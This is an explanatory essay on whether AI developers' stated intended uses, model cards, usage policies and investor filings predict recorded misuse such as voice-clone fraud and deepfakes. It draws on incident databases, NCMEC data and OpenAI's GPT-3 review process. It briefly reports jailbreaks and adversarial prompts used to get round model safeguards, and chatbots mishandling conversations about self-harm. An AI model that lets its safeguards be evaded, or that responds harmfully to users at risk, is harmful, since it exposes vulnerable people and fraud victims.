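# Do the stated uses of AI products predict how they are misused?

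## What counts as intended use and misuse, and how each is recorded

Developers of AI products state what the products are for in advertising, usage policies and model cards, which are short documents released with a model to describe its intended uses, limits and risks. People also use the same products to cheat, harass and impersonate others. For example, vendors sell voice-cloning software for narrating audiobooks and dubbing films, and fraudsters use it to phone people in a familiar voice and ask for money. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the database's editors an example case of such a scam, in which a bank employee intervenes when the victim is about to transfer the money.

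Does a product's advertised use predict its misuse, and do developers' rules and checks measurably reduce that misuse? The answers depend a good deal on how intended use and misuse are defined, and on who keeps the records.

A product's stated intended use is what its developer publicly says it is for, in marketing, documentation or a model card. Misuse is deliberate use of an AI system in a way that causes harm or is meant to. It excludes accidents and system errors. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations without checking them is careless but has not misused the chatbot in this sense. A fraudster who clones a voice has misused the software, even if it worked as designed.

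Developers discourage misuse in several ways. An acceptable-use policy is the part of the contract that lists what users may not do. Onboarding friction is any hurdle before first use, such as a payment, a waiting list, a recording of a speaker consenting to have their voice cloned, or a review of how the customer plans to use the product. Some hurdles require only self-attestation, an unverified statement that the use is permitted, often made by ticking a box. In a know-your-customer check, the developer verifies who the customer is using an identity document, a company record or similar proof.

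Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Under this definition, the provider specifies the purpose in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

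The Act's definition of misuse mentions neither malice nor harm. A nurse who means well but runs a triage tool on patients outside the age range in its manual could come under Article 3(13). But if the maker of an app advertises it for undressing photographs of real people, a customer who uses it that way is following the intended purpose. Article 3(13) therefore does not cover that customer, although a definition based on deliberate harm does.

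### What a stated use might predict

A stated use might predict the kind of misuse, its aim and victims, or its amount, and it can predict one of these without predicting the others. For example, anyone who knows that a product copies voices can guess that its misuse will involve copied voices. But they cannot tell from this whether users will impersonate a relative to ask a grandmother for bail money or fake a politician's statements, or whether one user in a thousand or one in a million will misuse the product.

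Even the kind of misuse is harder to guess for general-purpose products. If a developer says a chatbot helps with writing, coding and research, that rules out few kinds of misuse, since fraud involves writing and hacking involves coding.

Different claims about misuse also need different evidence. A few well-documented cases can establish that a kind of misuse occurs. Claims about its typical aims and victims need many cases and some reason to think that the recorded cases resemble the rest. A claim about how much misuse occurs needs a rate, meaning the number of people who misuse the product in some period divided by the number who use it. Public records contain many cases but almost no rates because of how people compile those records.

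### How the records are made

Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms. Volunteers submit documents, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what each document shows. According to the database's own history, its compilers built the early collection partly by searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

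A submission becomes an incident if it describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system that contributed to it, some harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Two other rules in Atherton and McGregor's guide affect counts of misuse. First, editors may enter a coordinated campaign as one incident, and should not open a separate record for every post, image or transaction. Second, an event usually does not qualify as near harm if the system's own safeguard stopped it. Something outside the system has to intervene, as the bank employee did. A scam that the voice-cloning product itself blocked would therefore normally not be recorded, so the database is a poor source of evidence about safeguards that worked.

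The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is also a curated collection, but its scope is wider because it includes controversies as well as incidents. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, the repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open, public-interest resource.

The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a third collection, which is largely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

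1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them decides the label of the event.
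4. Another model checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor, and if so groups them together.

The monitor collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event, which can inflate counts because newspapers return to the same crime when someone sues or stands trial. Mengesha and colleagues searched a set of the monitor's US records for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. The same search in the AI Incident Database produced an undercount. Its 12 entries for 2025 stood for between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a couple of them summarised behaviour across whole platforms.

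All three collections depend heavily on what becomes public. Before a harm reaches a database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. Mengesha and colleagues judge that dramatic, English-language cases with vocal victims are the most likely to reach one. Fraud is less likely to, because a victim may never learn that the voice on the telephone was synthetic. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor holds only a subset of incidents, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's trends as patterns of media coverage.

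Companies hold much of the information that public databases lack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that these databases rely on voluntary, public information and so usually leave out sensitive material such as activity logs. A developer may have those logs, along with account histories and payment details. Companies publish some of this information in transparency reports, which periodically give enforcement figures such as the number of accounts banned or the amount of material reported to the authorities. In its report on child sexual abuse material for 2025, for example, Amazon states that its photo-storage service reported 21,437 images affecting 3,069 accounts. Amazon does not state how many accounts the service has or how many images the scanning missed.

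Threat reports are companies' accounts of misuse operations they found and stopped, such as those run by fraud rings or state-backed hacking groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published them. The reports can be very informative about aims and methods, because investigators can follow one group through many conversations. But they include only cases that the companies caught and chose to report.

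Companies' own reports rarely fill the gap in the databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) merged the three public collections into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. Those companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of misuses on record depends on three quantities:

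recorded misuse = users × share who misuse × share detected and reported

Mengesha and colleagues make the same point in epidemiological terms. A raw count of incidents depends on how willing people are to report, how many people are exposed, and how often exposure leads to harm. Incident databases and transparency reports provide only the count, not these three factors, even when the company publishing a transparency report knows how many users it has.

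An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A product has 1,000,000 users, and its developer introduces an identity check.

| Invented figures | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who misuse the product | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share of them caught | 20% | 50% |
| Accounts banned | 200 | 300 |

Bans rise by half while misuse falls by 40%. A journalist who saw only the bottom row would report that misuse was getting worse. Conversely, a company that dismisses its investigators can publish a falling number of bans while misuse grows.

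The number of users can be misleading in the same way, though the estimates that show this concern failures by chatbots rather than misuse by people. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of US conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to talk of suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations on the subject rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share handled badly fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

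That calculation was possible because OpenAI had published how often such conversations occur. The equivalent figure rarely exists for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by dividing by the general population, which they call a weak denominator because it is a poor measure of the people fraudsters target.

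A developer could estimate the share of misusers it catches by searching twice with independent methods and looking at the overlap, a technique called capture–recapture. Suppose, in the invented example, that an automatic filter finds 200 misusers and a separate manual audit finds 100, of whom 20 were also found by the filter. The filter caught 20% of the misusers in the audit, and if it caught the same share of all misusers, there are about 1,000 in total. That total will be too low if people who are good at evading the filter are also good at evading the auditors, which seems likely.

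### The 2025 rise in reports to NCMEC

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material that they become aware of on their services, which they do through NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an apparent 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025.

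About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was scanning images and videos from the public web before training its models on them. None of these reports involved misuse of an Amazon AI product. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that human reviewers had confirmed abuse material in only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 matches, and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. At least 12,000 more reports also concerned material in training data, so roughly three-quarters of the year's total came from companies checking training data.

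Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blames a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form for the mistaken impression of a surge in AI-made images. Companies ticked it for AI-made images, for text prompts that asked for such images and for attempts to upload existing abuse material. Amazon ticked it for material in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in NCMEC's figures for the first half of 2025. The *New York Times* presented those figures as a surge in AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. The explanation emerged only in January 2026, when Bloomberg investigated.

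Among the remaining reports, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still counts more than 182,000 of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. Another 133,000 had some connection to AI but too little detail to classify. Reports of real misuse very likely rose, but it is hard to tell by how much because the 2024 figure may have the same flaw. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it ticked the same box on all of them, they made up nearly half of that year's 67,000.

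The records also undercount AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports had flagged just over 11,000. The 2026 total may fall steeply for reasons unrelated to what offenders do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists human review of matches from the public web, before they are reported, among Amazon's changes.

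Changes in the law can affect a count just as much. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 act made such reports compulsory. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the rise to the act and describes the new number as more realistic.

### What a test of a safeguard needs

A developer that wants to know whether an identity check reduced misuse needs figures from before and after the change, gathered in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, because a constant bias cancels out when periods are compared. That holds only if the method of measurement stays the same, and a safeguard can easily change it. An identity check may deter some misusers, but it also helps the company recognise banned customers who return, so the share of misuse detected changes at the same time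 as the amount of misuse. Complaints from victims, or an audit of randomly chosen accounts by the same method in both periods, would be better measures because the check does not affect how they are gathered. Mengesha and colleagues also find that the available data would be hard to match to the period of a policy change.

The test also needs a comparison group, because misuse might have fallen anyway, for example if the police broke up a fraud ring that month. The company can get one by applying the check in one country and leaving it out in a similar one. Suppose that misusers fall from 1,000 to 600 where the check applies, as in the invented example, and from 1,000 to 800 where it does not. The check then accounts for about 200 of the 400 drop, provided the number of misusers would otherwise have fallen equally in both countries.

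Displacement is the movement of misuse to another product or site after one becomes harder to use. People who fail an identity check can try a competitor, or download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Suppose the check drives away 400 of a product's 1,000 misusers, and 300 of them carry on elsewhere. Misuse of the product falls by 40%, but misuse by the original 1,000 people falls by only 10%. The developer's records will not show this, because they do not cover what people do after they leave. Tracing those people takes data from rival services, victims, or the forums where people share advice on which tools still work.

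## Developers' written warnings compared with recorded incidents

Public records seldom show how often AI products are misused, but they contain enough cases to test whether the harms developers write about resemble the harms later recorded in incident databases. Developers write about harm in model cards, investor filings and acceptable-use policies. Even a statement of intended use is a kind of forecast, because someone who knows what a product makes can try to guess how people will abuse it.

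### Risks named in model cards

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for download. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related subjects, and found such a section in 64,116 of them, or 14%. About 85% of these sections named no risks. In 52,983 cards the developer had left the template's request for risk details unchanged, and some of the others only referred the reader to another card. Developers named at least one risk in the remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total.

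The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the individual risks from those cards and sort them into seven categories. They did the same with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They took researchers' views from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. Its compilers had already labelled each risk by hand.

Malicious use accounted for 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, 17% of those in the repository and 22% of the recorded incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Developers wrote more about bias and toxic output (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and about models that fail at their task or behave unreliably (37% compared with 24%).

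The gap between developers' warnings and recorded incidents is too wide for labelling errors to explain. The gap between researchers and incidents is less certain, because GPT-4o labelled the incidents while people labelled the repository. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time and wrongly placed 32 risks under malicious use. The same tendency would inflate the share of incidents labelled as malicious use.

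When developers did mention misuse, they were often vague. One entry in the catalogue, for a model that turns text into video, reads "outputs realistic faces". That could refer to fake dating profiles, investment fraud or a forged speech, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to prepare for. Between October 2022 and July 2024, the share of risks that concerned malicious use rose fourfold, to the 4% reported above. Rao and colleagues link this rise to the spread of models that handle images and sound as well as text. Over the same period, the share of cards with any risk section fell from 17% to 14%.

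Even so, 4% does not measure how well developers foresee misuse, because the cards and the incidents concern different sets of systems. Hugging Face hosts downloadable models, most of them language models, whereas the incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female chief executive. Rao and colleagues did not trace each incident to the card of the model involved, so their figures cannot show whether the developer of a model used for fraud had warned of fraud. They also do not cover cards that developers added or revised after July 2024.

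The percentages also measure different things, because the developers' are roughly shares of sentences and the incidents' are shares of events. Suppose a card lists nine technical flaws and one danger, that people may use the model to write scam emails. Misuse makes up only 10% of the risks mentioned, but if scammers then use the model that way, the developer correctly foresaw the misuse. Copying further distorts the developers' percentages. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% duplicated another one word for word, so one popular paragraph can be counted hundreds of times. A fairer test would take models that people are known to have misused and count how many of their cards mentioned that misuse beforehand.

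### Guessing the misuse from the medium

A statement of intended use nearly always shows which medium a product works in, even if it contains no warning. For example, a company that sells narration is selling synthetic speech. How well does knowing the medium predict how the product will be misused?

The best data for an estimate are now old. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered 191 cases of deliberate misuse from media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. The team, who worked at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, recorded each case's tactics, medium and purpose.

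In nearly nine cases out of ten, people misused the system's ordinary functions. Attacks on the systems, such as jailbreaks that remove a model's restrictions, came almost entirely from researchers demonstrating weaknesses. Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks outside research. In one, artists altered their own pictures to spoil them as training data, and in the other, a developer offered an uncensored chatbot. They caution that many jailbreaks may never reach the press. Still, if misusers mostly want the advertised function, as this pattern suggests, a description of that function should give some indication of how the product will be misused.

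It carries a fair amount for audio. Impersonation, meaning that someone takes on a real person's identity and acts in that person's name, makes up 28 of the 51 audio counts in the data. Across all media it makes up 56 of 258. (The 191 cases produce 258 counts because one case can involve several tactics or media.) The ratio between the two shares is

(28 ÷ 51) ÷ (56 ÷ 258) = 55% ÷ 22% ≈ 2.5

Impersonation is about two and a half times as common in audio misuse as in recorded misuse generally, and about four times as common as in the other three media combined, where it makes up 28 of 207 counts.

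The same calculation for every medium, using the most common tactic in each, gives the following:

| Medium | Counts | Most common tactic | Share in this medium | Share in all media | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 51 | Impersonation | 55% | 22% | 2.53 |
| Video | 43 | Impersonation | 49% | 22% | 2.25 |
| Text | 78 | Producing or spreading content in bulk | 31% | 17% | 1.80 |
| Image | 86 | Fake online personas | 20% | 19% | 1.06 |

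Images are misused in so many ways that knowing the medium barely helps predict the type of misuse. Fake personas, fabricated evidence, bulk content, altered pictures of real people, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material each make up between 10% and 20% of the image counts. Text misuse is somewhat more concentrated, with bulk content the most common type, followed by fake personas (23%) and fabricated evidence (15%). Video has two main misuses, one of which is intimate imagery, at a quarter of the video counts.

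Always guessing impersonation as the tactic would be right for 56 of the 258 counts, or 22%. Guessing the most common tactic for each medium raises this to 28 + 21 + 24 + 17 = 90, or 35%, but the guess is still wrong about two times in three. The 35% also overstates the method's accuracy, because the same cases supply both the guesses and the test.

The audio ratio depends partly on definitions. Marchal and colleagues class a fake recording of a politician speaking as impersonation, but they usually class a fake still picture of the same politician as "appropriated likeness". If the two count as one tactic, the audio ratio drops from 2.5 to 2.0. Press coverage also matters, because journalists are more likely to report a forged call from a president than one from a landlord. Both calls are impersonation, but other tactics may get even less coverage. With only 51 audio counts, I would not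 rely on the second digit of any of these ratios.

Developers can guess the tactic correctly and still not know what it will be used for. In the same data, impersonation was used for fraud 22 times and to manipulate public opinion 20 times. In one case, a finance employee sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues. In another, an imitation of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. Intimate imagery was used for profit 11 times and for harassment 8 times. A product's medium narrows down the kind of misuse by limiting what the product can make, but the aim comes from the user, and users with different aims can ask for the same recording.

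Knowing about society is often more useful for predicting who the victims will be than knowing about the product. Most of the harassment cases involved intimate images. All the people targeted in them were female, and many were school pupils or celebrities, which a reader could not have predicted from the description of an image editor.

### Incidents without a product

Researchers often cannot compare a misused product's stated use with its actual misuse, because the incident records do not show whose product it was. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled up to September 2026, 3,828 (43%) fall under malicious use, and for 1,706 of those the records list no company or other organisation as the system's provider or deployer. For example, someone who reads that a gang used "AI" to copy a voice often cannot tell whose software it was or how the vendor advertised it.

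The 43% is nearly twice the 22% that Rao and colleagues found with the same categories. The difference may come from the data and labelling rather than from a doubling of misuse as a share of AI harm. Rao and colleagues used only the AI Incident Database, while about two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from the OECD's largely automated monitor, and the two studies used different language models to label incidents.

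Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model compare each harm with the system's stated use. Under their codebook, the model writes one clause on what the provider presents the system as being for, then labels the harm as within that purpose, misuse or unclear. For misuse, it also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. A count of these labels would be direct evidence of how often harm departs from stated use, but the paper and its appendices do not give one. The codebook assigns the label a column in the team's released dataset, so others could do the count.

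The coder for such a tally is allowed to use only the incident record and the news articles linked to it, so the "intended purpose" would come from journalists and database editors and might differ from the vendor's own marketing. A customer who uses an undressing app as advertised would also presumably count as acting within its purpose, as under the EU's AI Act.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, lists deepfake video generation as the most common "primary purpose" of the systems involved. Allmendinger and colleagues tell their coder not to copy the purpose fields in incident databases, because in cases of misuse those fields often record what the misuser wanted. The tracker's label may have the same flaw, in which case it isn't evidence that vendors advertise these systems for making deepfakes.

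### Warnings to investors

Company filings are another source of written warnings when the company is known and its shares trade in the United States. Such companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues checked the filings from before and after each of their 1,901 matched incidents.

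Among the matched cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 42% were of a type that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. This category also includes impersonation, extortion and intimate deepfakes of individuals. Only the earlier filing matters for prediction. Allmendinger and colleagues report that, where a company had not warned of fraud beforehand, it added the risk afterwards in 25% of cases. The 42% are therefore roughly the other three-quarters of the unwarned cases, so companies had given no advance warning in about 56% of all fraud cases and had warned in about 44%. They had warned in advance in 45% of incidents of every type, so they warned of fraud about as often as of other harms.

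These warnings often lack detail. In a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after the incident, nearly half the matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Alphabet's filings, for instance, list risks of "harmful content, inaccuracies" and several other problems together, and one word in such a list can be enough to count the company as having foreseen an incident.

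The timing also suggests that companies were responding more to general alarm about AI than to misuse of their own products. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of risk, and 94% of these came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. At the end of 2022, only one company warned that AI could contribute to cyberattacks or weapons, but 45% of companies did by the third quarter of 2026.

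Filings are a weak test for the makers of generative tools. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because many cases have no named company. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Some of the fraud cases concern platforms that showed the output, as when Facebook ran deepfake scam advertisements. A social network's failure to warn investors about such advertisements is evidence about the network, but not about the company that sold the software used to make the videos.

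### Lists of forbidden uses

Acceptable-use policies deal with misuse much more directly. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots and image generators. Klyman read each policy line by line, gave every distinct prohibition its own category, and counted 127 categories as of April 2024.

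Bans on misinformation or disinformation and on harassment or abuse were the most common, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer developers explicitly prohibited political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7) or surveillance (7). The lists ranged from 69 prohibited uses at Anthropic and 46 at OpenAI to 6 at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

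Intended-use statements are very different. Klyman also describes seven models that developers had released without an acceptable-use policy, and quotes what six of the developers wrote about intended use. xAI's card for its Grok-1 model lists "question answering, information retrieval, creative writing and coding assistance". EleutherAI, a research group, describes its GPT-NeoX as a research model and not a product. Only Meta mentions deliberate harm, warning in its card for a music generator against music that creates a hostile environment for people. None of the six mentions fraud, impersonation or intimate images. These developers had chosen not to publish prohibitions, so they may be less inclined than others to write about misuse anywhere. Still, the omission is hardly surprising, because the purpose of an intended-use statement is to tell customers what they can do with a product.

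The 4% from the model cards may understate what developers foresaw, because Rao and colleagues searched the risk sections of cards and would have missed prohibitions that appear only in a licence. A developer who writes about bias in the card and fraud in the licence has foreseen both, but the search would have found only the bias. Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the licence of Meta's Llama 2, which incorporates an acceptable-use policy with 44 prohibited uses. Those models are a small fraction of the site, so their licence cannot account for the whole gap.

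Developers have a legal reason to put misuse in the acceptable-use policy and technical limits in the model card. A developer can restrict or close the account of a user who breaches the policy. A model card is not a contract, and licences and terms of service do not generally refer to it, so calling a use "out of scope" in the card does not forbid it.

### Do prohibitions anticipate misuse better?

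Klyman's counts and those of Marchal and colleagues cover nearly the same period, so they can be roughly compared. Manipulation of public opinion was the most common goal of recorded misuse, at 27% of cases, and disinformation is one of the two most common prohibitions. Fraud was the goal in 18% of cases, and Klyman lists scams and impersonation among the things that policies commonly forbid. All 30 policies also prohibit illegal content. Bans on harassment and child abuse material are widespread too, though both are rarer in the case reports. Prohibitions cover far more of the recorded misuse than statements of intended use do, since those statements usually name no misuse.

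However, a policy can cover a misuse without predicting it. One that forbids anything illegal covers every fraud ever committed with the product, even if its author anticipated none of them. To count as a prediction, a list would also have to leave out what does not happen, or at least rank what it includes, and the policies do neither. Discrimination and privacy violations each appear in 21 policies, but Marchal and colleagues recorded only two cases that aimed at hate and two attacks on private data, and researchers carried out both attacks.

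The number of uses a developer prohibits is not much of a signal either. Developers of open-weight models prohibited slightly more uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20). One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban places little burden on a developer that has no means of enforcing it. Some prohibitions protect the developer's business rather than prevent harm to others. For example, 16 of the 30 policies forbid customers to build a competing service.

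The dates also make it hard to tell whether developers anticipated misuse or reacted to it. Klyman's snapshot comes from April 2024, just after the last of the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected, so a developer could have read about a scam in 2023 and then banned it. Policies also change for commercial reasons. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. A proper test of anticipation would compare the version of each policy in force before an incident with what happened next.

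The bans and the recorded cases may agree because both follow media coverage. More policies explicitly prohibited misinformation than child abuse material, and Klyman thinks this suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. Marchal and colleagues took their cases from media reports. If newspapers report heavily on election deepfakes, developers will ban them and researchers will count them, whether or not they are the most common misuse.

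Developers' policies do not prohibit some of the recorded misuse. Marchal and colleagues describe campaign staff who used generated images to improve a candidate's reputation without disclosing it, and activists and video makers who gave voices to dead children. Private individuals, and sometimes small companies, filled online shops with cheap generated books. These practices can deceive people but often break none of the tool's rules. In 21% of the cases the goal was to make money, and much of this misuse consisted of low-quality content produced in bulk. Only 9 of the 30 policies restricted political content as such, and those of Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

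Prohibitions and intended uses therefore help predict different aspects of misuse. A product's stated function helps predict the kind of act, quite well for audio and video but poorly for images. A prohibition is more useful for predicting the aim, since "fraud" and "harassment" name what a user wants to achieve. Neither reliably predicts the victim. ElevenLabs, the only developer of an audio model in Klyman's sample, specifically prohibited attempts to trick "us or other users" into revealing account details such as passwords. This ban was plausibly written with voice fraud in mind, but it protects the company and its customers, and a pensioner who answers a call from a cloned voice is usually not a customer.

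### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

A prohibition's effect on misuse depends on whether people obey it and whether the developer enforces it. Klyman expects corporate customers to comply, because their lawyers are cautious, but doubts that a policy changes how the average individual behaves. Enforcement is difficult even for closed models, since users can get around safeguards with adversarial prompts or by further training a model through the developer's own interface. Developers usually cannot see how open-weight models are used. Klyman also reads the EU AI Act as requiring providers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce them.

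Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. The main attempt to track such openness is an annual index that scores companies on 100 items of information. For the 2024 edition, the organisers asked each company to submit a report, and several companies then clarified how their usage policies work and how they enforce them.

That progress has not lasted at every company. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the team raised the standard for several items and assessed some companies for the first time, according to the project's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). But most of the companies scored in both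 years also received lower scores, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14, and some stopped publishing information they had published before.

Wan and colleagues rank the use of models after release, and its effects, among the subjects on which companies are least open. An outsider can read what a company forbids but will struggle to find out how many customers do it anyway. Partnership on AI tracked 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) and called progress on publishing such information uneven. It also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosures into private channels, where independent researchers cannot compare them with the public record of incidents.

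## GPT-3 and the review of each customer's purpose, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's early language models allow a fairer test of foresight than most products do, because the company published the misuse it feared before release and later compared it with the misuse it found. From 2020 to 2022, OpenAI also reviewed what each customer planned to build before the customer could launch it.

### What OpenAI feared

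In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as good uses. The bad uses it listed were misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing.

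OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version less than a tenth of the full size, to give people time to study each model before the next came out. When it published the full model that November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of spam and phishing and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and wrote far better. When OpenAI asked people whether a human or GPT-3 had written short news articles, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) warned that misuse is hard to anticipate because it often means repurposing a model for something its makers did not intend. The paper still listed several possible misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, cheating on essays,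 and pretexting, which means inventing a story to get information out of someone.

The researchers had little evidence of actual misuse. They monitored forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation, and found that talk of misusing language models rose and fell with media coverage. They found no successful deployments after the initial burst of interest in GPT-2. The threat analysts they consulted saw no change in how state-backed groups operated.

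Outside researchers also judged the risks by what the model could do. A team at the Middlebury Institute with early access got GPT-3 to write antisemitic text in Russian from English prompts. Its paper, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), warned of cheap extremist propaganda. A workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), left open whether profit-driven spam or state disinformation was the greater concern.

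### How the review worked

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3 for download. It sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one reason for this choice, since it could withdraw access from a customer but could not recall a downloaded model. A developer who wanted to launch a product went through these steps:

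1. The developer applied for access and waited for OpenAI to admit them to a private trial.
2. Once admitted, they could build the product and try it on up to five people, including colleagues. A handbook for developers, Packt's *Going live*, warned that anyone who went further without approval could lose access immediately.
3. To launch, they filled in OpenAI's pre-launch review form. They confirmed that they had read the guidelines, outlined the use, and described the intended users and the safeguards. They also sent a video of up to two minutes for each feature, which had to show at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input.
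4. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

The form required developers to demonstrate the product as well as attest to its use. But it did little to verify their identity, since applicants could write "N/A" if they had no LinkedIn profile or website and "Personal Usage" if they had no company.

OpenAI's decision depended heavily on how open-ended the product was. A tool that writes anything at any length is much easier to abuse than one that sorts customer complaints into five categories. Developers could reduce the risk by filtering the output, limiting its length or having a person check it. OpenAI refused some uses outright, including harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). In February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts.

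OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list that November, so developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, but they still needed approval to launch. From 25 October 2022, they could launch without waiting for a decision, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their products, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Between those dates, they filled in a simpler registration form, on which they confirmed their own compliance and agreed to send OpenAI an identifier for each end user.

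### The misuse that OpenAI found

By March 2022, OpenAI had watched customers use GPT-3 for nearly two years. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse the model. They had a much wider range of purposes than producing disinformation for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. These included purposes that OpenAI had not anticipated and others that it had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent". Its examples were "spam promotions for dubious medical products and roleplaying of racist fantasies".

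OpenAI wrote that its two example cases had featured less prominently than influence operations in its early risk assessments. It did not say that influence operations were absent, or even that they were rarer than spam. It also did not say which of the two examples it had failed to anticipate.

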